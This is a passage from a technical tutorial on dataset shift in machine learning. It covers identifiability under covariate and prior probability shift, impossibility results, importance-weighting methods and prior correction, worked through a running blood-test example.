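Conversely, if the support condition holds and the weight depends only on the features, then q(x, y) = h(x)p(x, y) for some function h. Summing over the labels gives q(x) = h(x)p(x). Dividing the first equation by the second gives q(y | x) = p(y | x) wherever q(x) is positive, which is covariate shift. The proof for prior probability shift is the same with the features and labels swapped.

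For the blood test, the scores gave two equations for four unknown weights. Under covariate shift, ill and healthy people with the same score have the same weight, so the weights are simply the averages found earlier, 1.62 for high scorers and 0.68 for low scorers. Under prior probability shift, people with the same diagnosis have the same weight whatever their score, which leaves two unknowns in two equations:

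$$0.18\,w(\text{ill})+0.16\,w(\text{healthy})=0.55,$$

$$0.02\,w(\text{ill})+0.64\,w(\text{healthy})=0.45.$$

The solution is 2.5 for ill people and 0.625 for healthy people. Ill people are 20% of the source, so their share of the target is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, as before.

The weights for covariate shift also reproduce the earlier answer, since 0.18 × 1.62 + 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.305. Tasche suggests comparing the two calculations as a cross-check. With real data, averaging the posteriors requires an estimate of P(Y | X), while the weighted sum requires an estimate of q(x)/p(x). If the two results disagree, at least one of the estimates is poor. The same weights can be used to train a classifier.

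### Covariate shift needs the source to cover the target

The posteriors come from the source, so every feature value in the target must also occur in the source. Under covariate shift, the support condition requires nothing more, because any label that is possible for a feature value in the target is also possible for it in the source.

Suppose instead that 45% of people in the second region score high, 45% score low and 10% score above the top of the scale, which no one in the first region did. The first two groups contribute 0.45 × 0.529 + 0.45 × 0.030 = 0.252 to the share of ill people. The third group could contribute anything from 0 to 0.1, so the share lies between 25.2% and 35.2%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

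Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, trace this problem to the definition of conditional probability, which leaves the source posterior arbitrary on any set Z of feature values that has probability zero in the source. If Z has positive probability in the target, the formula for the share of ill people under covariate shift splits into two parts:

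$$Q(\text{ill})=\sum_{x\notin Z}p(\text{ill}\mid x)\,q(x)+\sum_{x\in Z}p(\text{ill}\mid x)\,q(x).$$

The second part can be anything between 0 and Q(Z). In the example, Z is the set of off-scale scores. Chen and Xia note that some researchers rule out the problem with an extra assumption. This assumption is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference, and support overlap in importance sampling.

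A source that covers the same range as the target may still fail the condition. If the source laboratory reports exact values on a continuous scale and the target laboratory rounds to whole numbers, each whole number has probability zero in the source and positive probability in the target. In practice people would treat 36.98 and 37 as the same reading, but this also assumes that the posterior changes little between nearby values.

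In the later version, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) state the result as a lemma and apply it to concept shift. Earlier bounds on the target error include the average difference between the source and target posteriors. Where the supports differ, one posterior is arbitrary, so this term has no definite value and cannot be estimated. Chen and Xia replace it with a comparison between pairs of nearby feature values, one from the source and one from the target. The pairs come from optimal transport, which rearranges one distribution into another with the least total movement.

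Chen and Xia's new measure is defined even when the supports don't match, but it no longer separates concept shift from covariate shift. In the blood test under exact covariate shift, the optimal rearrangement moves 21% of the population from low to high. The measure then compares the 3.0% chance of illness for a low result with the 52.9% chance for a high one. Without the small smoothing term that Chen and Xia add, the measured concept shift is 0.21 × 0.499 = 0.105, although the posteriors have not changed. Calculating the measure also requires labels from the target.

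Another way to handle missing overlap is to know the mathematical form of the posterior, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists as the alternative to overlap in guarantees for covariate shift. For example, if the risk of illness is known to follow a two-parameter curve in age, a hospital can estimate the parameters from patients under 50 and extend the curve to patients over 60. This works only if the curve also holds at ages for which the hospital has no data.

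### Prior probability shift needs distinguishable classes

Under prior probability shift, every class in the target must also occur in the source, because otherwise its feature distribution is unknown. A feature value that occurs in no source class can appear in the target only if a new class does. If nobody in the source has an off-scale score, finding one in the second region would therefore be evidence against prior probability shift. Under covariate shift, such a score is allowed, but the source provides no information about it.

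The equations for the class priors must also have only one solution. Suppose that two sets of priors give the same feature distribution, and let d(y) be the difference between them for class y. Then

$$\sum_y d(y)\,p(x\mid y)=0\quad\text{for every }x.$$

If the only solution is d(y) = 0 for every class, the two sets of priors must be identical. In that case the class-conditional distributions are linearly independent, meaning that no class's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others', even with negative weights.

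If the class-conditional distributions p(x | y) are linearly dependent, some nonzero vector d satisfies Σ_y d(y) p(x | y) = 0 for every x. Summing this equation over x shows that the entries of d add up to zero. Adding a small enough multiple of d to any all-positive priors therefore gives different priors with the same feature distribution.

With two classes, linear independence only requires the two feature distributions to differ. They do for the blood test, which gives a high score to 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. If a broken test gave a high score to 20% of both groups, the equation for q would become 0.2 = 0.2, and every value of q would solve it.

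With more than two classes, the condition can fail even if all the distributions differ. In the earlier example of three diseases, 90% of people with disease A score high, compared with 10% with disease B and 50% with disease C. The distribution for C is the average of those for A and B, so replacing people who have C with equal numbers who have A and B doesn't change the distribution of scores. A score with two values fails the condition for any three classes, because linear independence requires at least as many feature values as classes.

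A second feature can solve this. Suppose that 10% of people with A, 10% with B and 60% with C have a rash, and that these rates also stay the same. If 20% of people in the target have a rash, the share c with disease C satisfies 0.1 + 0.5c = 0.2, so c is 0.2. If half of all people in the target score high, the shares of A and B must both be 0.4.

### Other shifts leave unknowns behind

Concept shift has two definitions, depending on which marginal distribution stays fixed. If P(X) is fixed and P(Y | X) changes, the unlabelled target data have the same distribution as the source features, however much the posteriors have changed, so all m(k − 1) unknowns remain.

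If P(Y) is fixed and P(X | Y) changes, the source gives the k − 1 class priors, which leaves (m − 1)(k − 1) unknowns, or one for the blood test. If 20% of people in the second region are ill and 55% score high, anywhere from none to all of the ill people could have high scores, so the probability that a high scorer is ill could be anything from 0 to 0.2/0.55 = 0.364.

| Assumption | Unknowns left | Blood test |
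|---|---|---|
| None | m(k − 1) | 2 |
| Concept shift with P(X) fixed | m(k − 1) | 2 |
| Concept shift with P(Y) fixed | (m − 1)(k − 1) | 1 |
| Covariate shift, if the source covers the target | 0 | 0 |
| Prior probability shift, if the classes are linearly independent | 0 | 0 |

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of the shifts researchers had tackled. Without target labels, we need to know something else about how the conditional distribution changed, such as how fast it drifts over time.

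### Impossibility theorems for covariate shift

The count of unknowns assumes unlimited data. With many features, finite source and target samples may share no feature values. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions guarantee that a learner succeeds with finite samples. The learner receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. It succeeds if, with high probability, its target error is close to that of the best classifier in a given collection, such as all thresholds on a score.

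"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers covariate shift together with two other assumptions. The first is that the source and target feature distributions are similar, meaning that they give nearly the same probability to every region where two classifiers in the collection disagree. For thresholds, these regions are intervals. The second is that a single classifier in the collection has a low error on both the source and the target. Earlier work had proved that these two assumptions are enough together, even without covariate shift.

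The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If one is missing, then for every learner and all sample sizes there are a source and a target for which, with probability at least one half, the learner's error is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

Suppose first that no single classifier works well on both the source and the target. There are 200 scores, numbered in increasing order. The source uses only the odd-numbered scores and the target only the even-numbered ones, each with probability 1/100. Any interval contains at most one more score of one kind than of the other, so its source and target probabilities differ by at most one percentage point. Measured by these differences, the feature distributions are very similar.

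Suppose that every source case is healthy. The target cases could be all healthy or all ill, and covariate shift holds either way because no score occurs in both populations. The learner receives the same data in both situations. Any classifier it returns has error rates in the two situations that add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

This argument works for any collection of classifiers whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of feature values. The VC dimension is the largest number of feature values that they can label in every possible way.

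An example where the features are not similar uses classifiers that predict class 1 below some threshold between 0 and 1, and class 0 above it. The source is spread over the whole range, with class 1 up to 0.97, class 0 from 0.97 to 0.99, and class 1 above 0.99. The target lies entirely above 0.99, at points between the source points.

If the target cases are all in class 1, predicting class 1 everywhere gives an error of 2% on the source and none on the target. If they are all in class 0, a threshold at 0.97 gives an error of 1% on the source and none on the target. In both situations some classifier does well on both source and target, but the learner cannot tell which situation it is in. This theorem covers collections of classifiers that behave like thresholds on some part of the feature space, including straight-line boundaries.

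Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant in this setting". This conclusion concerns worst cases, and both proofs use target points that never occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving every missing point a tiny source probability would not change the phenomenon. This is right for any given sample size, because a small enough probability will usually keep these points out of the sample. But once the probabilities are fixed, a large enough source sample will contain these points and their labels, so if the support condition holds, the obstacle is the amount of data.

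They also warn that reweighting the source to resemble the target can turn a good classifier into a very bad one. In their example, the source and target have opposite labels at the same feature values. This violates covariate shift, so the example is not evidence against reweighting when covariate shift holds.

### How much data covariate shift can require

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the amount of data needed can be prohibitive even when the source covers the target well. Urner's doctoral thesis, *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013), sets out the conditions. There are N feature values, and the features determine the label. No feature value is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. The learner knows that all target cases belong to the same class but not which one, and a single labelled target case would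 reveal which.

Even so, with s labelled source cases and t unlabelled target cases, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε + δ below one half, if

$$s+t<\min\left\{\sqrt{N\ln 2},\ \sqrt{N\ln\tfrac{1}{2(\varepsilon+\delta)}}\right\}-1.$$

If ε and δ are both one eighth, the learner needs at least 832 cases in total when there are a million feature values. With 30 yes-or-no features, which give about a billion feature values, it needs about 27,000. With 100 such features, it needs more than 900 trillion.

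The proof uses the same calculation as the birthday paradox. An example is a deck of a million different cards. Half have a 1 on the back and half have a 0, and no pattern connects the front to the back. The source sample comes from the whole deck, and the learner sees both sides. The target sample comes either from the 1s only or from the 0s only, and the learner sees just the fronts. The learner can tell which half the target sample came from only if some card turns up in both samples. With 400 draws per sample, the expected number of matches is 400 × 400/1,000,000 = 0.16, so there is usually no match and the learner has to guess.

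This problem also meets the definition of prior probability shift, because each card's probability within its class is the same in the source and the target, and only the class proportions change. The result is therefore not specific to covariate shift. With so few draws, the learner cannot estimate the posteriors or the class-conditional distributions.

If the learner knew the importance weights, the problem would be trivial. The weight is 2 for cards in the target's half and 0 for the rest, so one source card with a weight of 2 would reveal the class. Urner uses this to explain why the theorem doesn't contradict earlier guarantees for importance weighting, which assume that the learner knows the weights. It is difficult to estimate the weights for each feature value.

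Even when the label varies smoothly with the features, the learner can still need many cases. Urner extends the theorem to cases with d features, each between 0 and 1, where the labels of any two cases differ by at most L times the distance between them. This extension replaces N with (L + 1)^d, the number of points on a grid with spacing 1/L. With 20 features and L = 3, the learner needs about 873,000 cases.

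### What makes the problem easier

The card problem is hard partly because the source labels have no pattern. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that the problem is much easier if a learner can predict the source labels almost perfectly. Under covariate shift, a classifier's target error is its source error with each case weighted by w(x), so it is at most the source error times the largest weight. If no weight exceeds 2, a classifier with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 2%, even if it was trained without target data.

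Ben-David notes that this bound can become useless when some error is unavoidable. For the blood test, the source error is 18% and the largest weight is 1.62, so the target error is at most 29%. The true target error under covariate shift is 27%, and the bound doesn't help reduce it.

When the prior knowledge is about the target only, as in the card problem, Ben-David and Urner found settings in which samples only slightly larger than their lower bound are enough. Most of the data can be unlabelled target cases, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones, and the labelled source sample can be about as small as in ordinary learning.

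Ben-David also describes a guarantee for a method that gives each target case the label of its nearest source case. The guarantee assumes covariate shift, a source that isn't too sparse where the target is dense, and class boundaries that run through regions with few cases. The expected error is then at most twice the lowest possible error plus two terms. One depends on how many cases lie near a class boundary. The other shrinks with the source sample size n like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where d is the number of features, so with 20 features, halving it takes about two million times as much source data.

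All of these lower bounds concern the worst case that fits the assumptions. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that such cases may be rare. They instead average a learner's error over a probability distribution of possible problems, each with its own source, target and labelling rule. The best learner weights every labelling rule that fits the data by its probability, then gives each target case the most probable label.

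With unlimited data, this learner knows the correct label wherever the source has cases. Elsewhere, it relies on its initial distribution over problems. Suppose that 10% of target cases lie outside the source and that, given everything the learner has observed, each has an 80% chance of belonging to class 1. Predicting class 1 for all of them gives an expected error of 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Without that knowledge, the lowest expected error the learner could guarantee is 5%, by tossing a coin for each of those cases. The 80% figure has to come from experience with similar problems, because the data for this one problem cannot supply it.

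## Correcting for covariate shift by weighting training examples

Under covariate shift, P(Y | X) is the same in the source and target distributions, so it isn't obvious why estimating it from source data requires any correction.

Shimodaira argued in the 2000 paper that whether training examples need weighting depends on the model. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relationship between features and label, and misspecified otherwise. A correctly specified model needs no correction. A misspecified model can't match the true relationship everywhere, so its best parameter setting depends on how the cases are distributed across feature values.

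### A straight line through a curve

Suppose that a feature x can be 0, 1 or 2, and that the label is always x². Large values are rare in the source and common in the target.

| x | Label | Source share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |

The straight line with the smallest mean squared error on the source is 1.63x − 0.21. It predicts 3.05 at x = 2, where the label is 4. Few source cases have x = 2, but more target cases do, and the line's mean squared error on the target is 0.49. If we multiply each source case's squared error by its weight before averaging, the best line becomes 2.37x − 0.95. It predicts 3.79 at x = 2 and is less accurate than the first line at x = 0. Its mean squared error on the target is 0.19, the smallest possible for a straight line.

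A quadratic curve passes through all three points, so it has no error with or without weights. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, use likelihoods to explain why correctly specified models in general don't need weights either. At any x, the average log-probability that a model gives to the label is highest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. If one parameter setting gives the true probabilities at every x, it maximises the average over any distribution of x. With enough data, fitting to the source or the target therefore gives the same model.

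With limited data, weights make a correctly specified model less precise. Suppose the true relationship in the example had been a straight line plus random noise with variance σ². If the line is fitted to n source cases and n is large, error in the fitted line adds about 3.15σ²/n to the target error without weights and 4.72σ²/n with them. A line fitted to n labelled target cases would add 2σ²/n. So 1,000 source cases are as useful as about 640 labelled target cases if unweighted, and about 420 if weighted.

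Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove a general version for linear models with constant noise variance. If the model is correct, ordinary least squares has the lowest expected target error among all the weighted fits they consider and all averages of those fits. Feng and Tian also describe a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues for maximum likelihood, the method that chooses the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. Its excess target error is at most of order

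$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(I_Q\,I_P^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where the Fisher information matrices I_P and I_Q measure how sharply source and target data pin down the parameters. For the straight line, the trace is the 3.15 above. It grows when the target depends on parameters about which the source has little information.

### The procedure

The correction has three steps. The first is to estimate w(x) = q(x)/p(x) from the features of both samples, without using labels.

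The second is to choose the parameters θ that minimise the weighted average loss on the n labelled source cases,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big),$$

where ℓ is the loss, such as the squared error. By the identity for importance weights, this average has the target loss as its expected value for any fixed θ, provided that the source covers the target. Many people replace w by $w^\lambda$, with λ between 0 and 1, to make extreme weights less extreme. Setting λ to 0 gives no correction, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction.

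The third step is to choose λ and any other model settings by cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled data into parts, trains on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Under covariate shift, this measures the source error. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) therefore multiplies the loss on each held-out case by its weight.

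In their proof, the model trained without the held-out case can be treated as fixed because it doesn't depend on that case. The average of w(x) times the model's loss over the source then equals its average loss over the target. If each part contains a single case, the procedure gives an unbiased estimate of the target error of a model trained on n − 1 cases. This holds for any loss and any training method, as long as the weights are correct.

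One test of weighted cross-validation fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points on the curve sin(πx)/(πx). The source features were centred on 1 and the target features on 2. The curve mostly falls in the source region and rises in the target region, so the best line has a slope of about −0.6 for the source and 0.4 for the target. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean target error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose λ and 0.077 when weighted cross-validation did. The best choice in hindsight would have given 0.069, of which noise accounts for 0.0625. These results used the true weights, but estimated weights gave only slightly larger errors.

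Choosing a method for estimating the weights requires a separate criterion, based on the features alone, because weighted cross-validation cannot be run until the weights have been estimated.

### Three ways to estimate the ratio

Most methods estimate the ratio of the densities p(x) and q(x) directly because estimating each density separately and dividing has several problems, which Feng and Tian list. Dividing by a small estimated density magnifies any error in it. The two densities may also be complicated while their ratio is simple. For example, if only one of twenty independent features has shifted, the other nineteen cancel from the ratio, but we would still have to estimate their densities if we estimated p(x) and q(x) separately.

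**A classifier that separates source from target.** Pool the n_P source cases and n_Q target cases, and train a classifier to estimate s(x), the probability that a case with features x came from the source. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, use Bayes' theorem to show that

$$w(x)=\frac{n_P}{n_Q}\left(\frac{1}{s(x)}-1\right).$$

In the blood test example, 34% of scores in the first region (the source) and 55% in the second (the target) are high. A pool of 2,000 source scores and 1,000 target scores therefore has 680 high scores from the source and 550 from the target, so s(high) = 680/1,230 = 0.553. The weight is 2 × (1/0.553 − 1) = 1.62, as before. The formula doesn't use densities, so any classifier that gives good probabilities works. But a small error in the probability can double the largest weights. If the samples are the same size,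 for example, s = 0.02 gives a weight of 49 and s = 0.01 gives 99.

Bickel and colleagues also object to the usual practice of fitting the parameters that determine the weights first and those of the final classifier second, and instead fit both at once. The two sets of parameters depend on one another, so fitting them in sequence doesn't generally give the best combination.

**Kernel mean matching.** This method chooses one weight for each source case so that the weighted source has the same average features as the target. For the blood test, the only average to match is the share of high scores, so 0.34 w(high) must equal 0.55, which again gives 1.62. With continuous features, matching the averages of x is not enough, because two distributions can have the same mean and different shapes. Kernel mean matching therefore first maps each x to a much longer, usually infinite, list of features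 Φ(x), and minimises

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{i} w_i\,\Phi(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{j}\Phi(x'_j)\right\rVert^2,$$

where the x_i are source cases and the x'_j are target cases. Each weight must lie between 0 and a chosen limit B, and the weights must average close to 1. For suitable Φ, two distributions with the same average of Φ must be identical. Computers can solve the problem without ever writing out Φ, because the calculation needs only a similarity score, the kernel, for each pair of cases.

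The standard guarantee for kernel mean matching covers estimating the target average of a function that the kernel can represent. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that this guarantee requires about as many cases as the much simpler method of learning the function from the source and averaging its predictions over the target. They conclude that a finer analysis is needed to explain why kernel mean matching does well in practice.

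**Direct ratio fitting.** Kernel mean matching gives weights only for the source cases in the sample, so there is no ready way to test them on held-out data. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, instead fit a function that gives a weight for every x. It is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on target cases:

$$\hat w(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-c_l\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \alpha_l\ge 0.$$

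The centres are on target cases because the weights are large where the target is dense and the source is sparse. The heights α_l maximise the average of log ŵ(x) over the target cases, subject to ŵ(x) averaging 1 over the source cases. This is the same as making ŵ(x)p(x) as close as possible to q(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Raising the weights near target cases increases the average log weight, but the weights must then fall elsewhere to keep their source average at 1. Any local maximum of this problem is also a global maximum.

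To choose the width σ, they fit the bumps to some of the target cases and compute the average of log ŵ on the rest. This uses no labelled cases, which are usually scarce.

Adil and Błasiok give the first full guarantee for the classifier method with logistic regression, again for estimating a target average. The guarantee holds when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the Gaussians. The required sample size grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 256 times as many cases. They also prove that estimating the two densities separately can work if the densities come from a class that can be learned efficiently, large weights are rare in the target, and the user discards the cases with the largest estimated weights.

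### The cost in precision

Weights reduce the precision of an average because a few cases can dominate it. If the labels contain noise with variance σ² that doesn't depend on the features, the noise in a weighted average of n labels has variance σ²E_P[w²]/n. An unweighted average of m labels has noise variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{E_P[w^2]}.$$

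For the blood test, the weights are 1.62 for the 34% of source cases with high scores and 0.68 for the rest. So E_P[w²] = 0.34 × 1.62² + 0.66 × 0.68² = 1.20, and 1,000 source cases have an effective sample size of about 836. In the straight-line example, the weights are more uneven, and the effective sample size for 1,000 cases is 400. This is close to the 420 from the full calculation, but for most models the effective sample size is only a rule of thumb.

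The effective sample size can fall very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose that the source features are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each mean is 0.5 higher in the target. With one feature, E_P[w²] is $e^{0.25}$ = 1.28, and 1,000 cases count as 779. Each further feature multiplies E_P[w²] by 1.28 again. With 20 features it is $e^5$ = 148, so 1,000 cases count as about 7, even though each feature's mean has shifted by only half a standard deviation. Weighting on fewer features reduces this loss but requires further conditions.

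The weights in a sample can hide this problem. In the example with 20 features, most of E_P[w²] comes from source cases about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, in the direction of the target. A sample of 1,000 will almost never include one, so its weights look more even than the weights across the whole source distribution.

The weights for prior probability shift don't depend on the number of features. For the blood test they were 2.5 for ill people and 0.625 for healthy people, which gives E_P[w²] = 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.56. So 1,000 cases count as 640, fewer than the 836 under covariate shift. But the number would still be 640 if the hospital had measured 10,000 features.

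### Partial correction

In the Gaussian example, using $w^\lambda$ with λ = 0.5 and rescaling the weights to average 1 gives exactly the correct weights for a target halfway between the source and the real target. The effective sample size rises from 7 to 287, but a misspecified model will be the best one for that halfway target, not the real one. A smaller λ makes the fit more precise, but for a distribution further from the real target.

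The best λ depends on how wrong the model is, how noisy the labels are and how many cases there are, and it need not be 0 or 1. Weighted cross-validation picks a single value. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a model for each of several values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, and average the models. They choose each model's share of the average by minimising the squared distance between the averaged predictions and those of the fully weighted model, which is unbiased in large samples, plus a penalty for variance.

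They prove that if the linear model is misspecified and the weights have an upper limit, the mixture's excess error approaches that of the best possible mixture as the samples grow. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with the sample size, the mixture approaches the unweighted fit. The user doesn't have to know which situation applies.

They tested the method by predicting birth weight from details of the mother and the pregnancy, using American birth records from 2016 as the source and from 2024 as the target. The values below are the amounts by which each method's mean squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in units of 0.01 kg².

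| Labelled source cases | No weights | Full weights | λ chosen by weighted cross-validation | Model averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.100 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.234 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.105 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.070 | 0.051 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, while both forms of partial correction did better. Capping the largest tenth of the weights at a common value barely helped. The differences are small, with every column below 0.001 kg² at 200 cases. In simulations where the model omitted curved terms, the unweighted fit was hard to improve on when the data were few and noisy, but stronger weighting helped more as the noise fell.

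### Weights without an upper limit

Much of the theory assumes that no weight exceeds some limit B. This fails even for two Gaussians with equal variances and different means, because the ratio grows without limit in one direction. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid the problem by first estimating the ratio of the target to a mixture of the source and target,

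$$\phi(x)=\frac{q(x)}{(1-\alpha)\,p(x)+\alpha\,q(x)},$$

which can never exceed 1/α. They then cap the estimate slightly below 1/α and convert it back using

$$w(x)=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\phi(x)}{1-\alpha\,\phi(x)}.$$

The cap is necessary because, near the limit, a small change in φ produces a large change in the weight. With α = 0.5, φ = 1.980 corresponds to a weight of 100 and φ = 1.998 to a weight of 1,000.

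Liu and colleagues prove that kernel regression with these weights can learn almost as fast as if the true weights were known, but it may need many more unlabelled cases than labelled ones. If φ is only as smooth as their theory requires, the number of unlabelled cases has to grow as the square of the number of labelled cases. For smoother ratios, the exponent is closer to 1. They comment that estimating an unbounded ratio is harder than the regression it is meant to help.

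Their results assume that the kernel method can represent the true function. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, also study functions it cannot represent, though they treat the weights as known. When the weights have an upper limit, they obtain a minimax-optimal rate, meaning that no method's worst-case error shrinks faster. For unbounded weights they again use a cap, which gives a nearly optimal rate when the method can represent the function and a slower one when it can't.

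No method can completely avoid the added error from large weights. In *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how to estimate a target average, such as the mean of an unknown function or of its square, from noise-free source labels. They prove that every method's worst-case error is at least proportional to B, even if both feature distributions are known.

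They also give a method that nearly reaches this limit, using the weights only to correct a model's errors. They fit the model on half of the source data and average its predictions over the target. They then measure the model's errors on the other half and add the weighted average of those errors to the first result. If the model is accurate, the errors are small, so uneven weights do little damage. When the distributions are unknown, they estimate the weights and cap them. The estimate still converges to the right answer if either the model or the weights do, a property called double robustness.

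### Is the correction needed?

Storkey, in the 2009 volume, questions whether covariate shift requires weighting at all. On this view, a good enough model of the relationship between features and label would work for both populations. Weighting saves computation by making a simple model accurate in one region, so that we don't have to fit the more complicated one. In the straight-line example, the weighted line has to be refitted if the population moves again, whereas the quadratic has no error anywhere.

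In their 2008 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues reply to a similar criticism, that one should simply use a complex enough model. A model that is too complex has very high variance, so in practice one has to find the right level of complexity. People usually do this with cross-validation, which measures the wrong error under covariate shift unless we weight it. On this argument, even someone who trains without weights needs them to choose the model.

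The reply is right that somebody has to choose the model, but weighting won't necessarily help them choose. A weighted validation error loses precision just as a weighted fit does. With 20 shifted features and an effective sample of 7, it would be a poor guide to which model to choose. And if the candidate models are all nearly correct where the target has its cases, choosing by source error may do little harm. Feng and Tian cite a similar 2023 result by Ma and colleagues: when the weights have an upper limit and a kernel method can represent the true function, the unweighted fit already has a well-controlled target error. Kernel methods can be very flexible, so this extends Shimodaira's point well beyond straight lines.

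Large neural networks are more flexible still, and can give almost every training label a probability close to 1. The loss on those cases is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 4.5 changes very little. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton observed the consequences in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), where they trained image classifiers with one class weighted more heavily than the other. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training continued. Penalising large parameters restored some of it, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

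Ke Alexander Wang, Niladri Chatterji and colleagues later traced much of this to the loss function, in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2022). Under the usual logistic loss, the penalty for a correctly classified case falls like $e^{-z}$, where z is the network's margin of confidence. Since $w e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log w)}$, a weight of 4.5 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 1.5. That reduction becomes negligible as training pushes the margins ever higher. If the penalty instead falls like a power of z, a weight has the same effect as rescaling the margin by a constant factor, so its effect persists. They found that losses of this kind made weights effective again in networks that fit their training data perfectly.

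Weighted validation avoids the problem because it uses cases that the network has not fitted. Its guarantee holds for any training method, so one can train several networks without weights and choose between them with a weighted held-out sample, if its effective size is large enough.

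## Estimating new class proportions under prior probability shift

Under prior probability shift, a change in the class priors alters every posterior in a predictable way, so anyone who knows the new priors can correct a trained classifier's probabilities with simple arithmetic, without retraining it. If the new priors are unknown, there are two standard ways to estimate them from unlabelled target data.

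### Correcting the posteriors

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) begin with case-control studies, in which researchers might recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people. A classifier trained on data from such a study learns posteriors for a population in which half the people are ill.

To correct them, write Bayes' theorem for the class-conditional distribution in the source and in the target:

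$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)},\qquad q(x\mid y)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,q(x)}{q(y)}.$$

Prior probability shift makes the two left-hand sides equal, so

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\cdot\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x).$$

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class. We don't need to know it, because the target posteriors must add up to 1:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\dfrac{q(y')}{p(y')}\,p(y'\mid x)}.$$

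Multiplying each source posterior by the importance weight of its class, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the target posteriors. Charles Elkan derived the two-class version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

Suppose a case-control study of the blood test recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people. Among its high scorers, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 81.8% are ill. A doctor then uses the test in a town where 1% of people are ill. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for ill people and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for healthy people. Multiplying each group's share of the high scorers by its weight gives 0.818 × 0.02 = 0.016 and 0.182 × 1.98 = 0.360. A high scorer in the town therefore has only a 0.016/(0.016 + 0.360) = 4.3% chance of being ill.

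### Correcting a count of predictions

A simple way to estimate unknown priors is to count how many target cases the classifier assigns to each class. The count is usually wrong because the classifier makes mistakes. The confusion matrix method measures how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake on labelled source data, then uses these rates to correct the count.

Let ŷ be the class that the classifier predicts. The share of target cases that it assigns to class i is

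$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j).$$

The confusion matrix contains the probabilities p(ŷ = i | y = j). These are the same in the target data because the prediction depends only on the features, and the distribution of features within each class does not change. Each predicted class's share of the target data gives one equation, so with k classes there are k equations for the k unknown priors, however many features there are.

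With two classes, the solution is

$$q(1)=\frac{r-f}{t-f},$$

where r is the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to class 1, t is its true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. If it predicts "ill" for high scorers, t is 0.9, f is 0.2 and r is 0.55 in the second region, which again gives 0.5.

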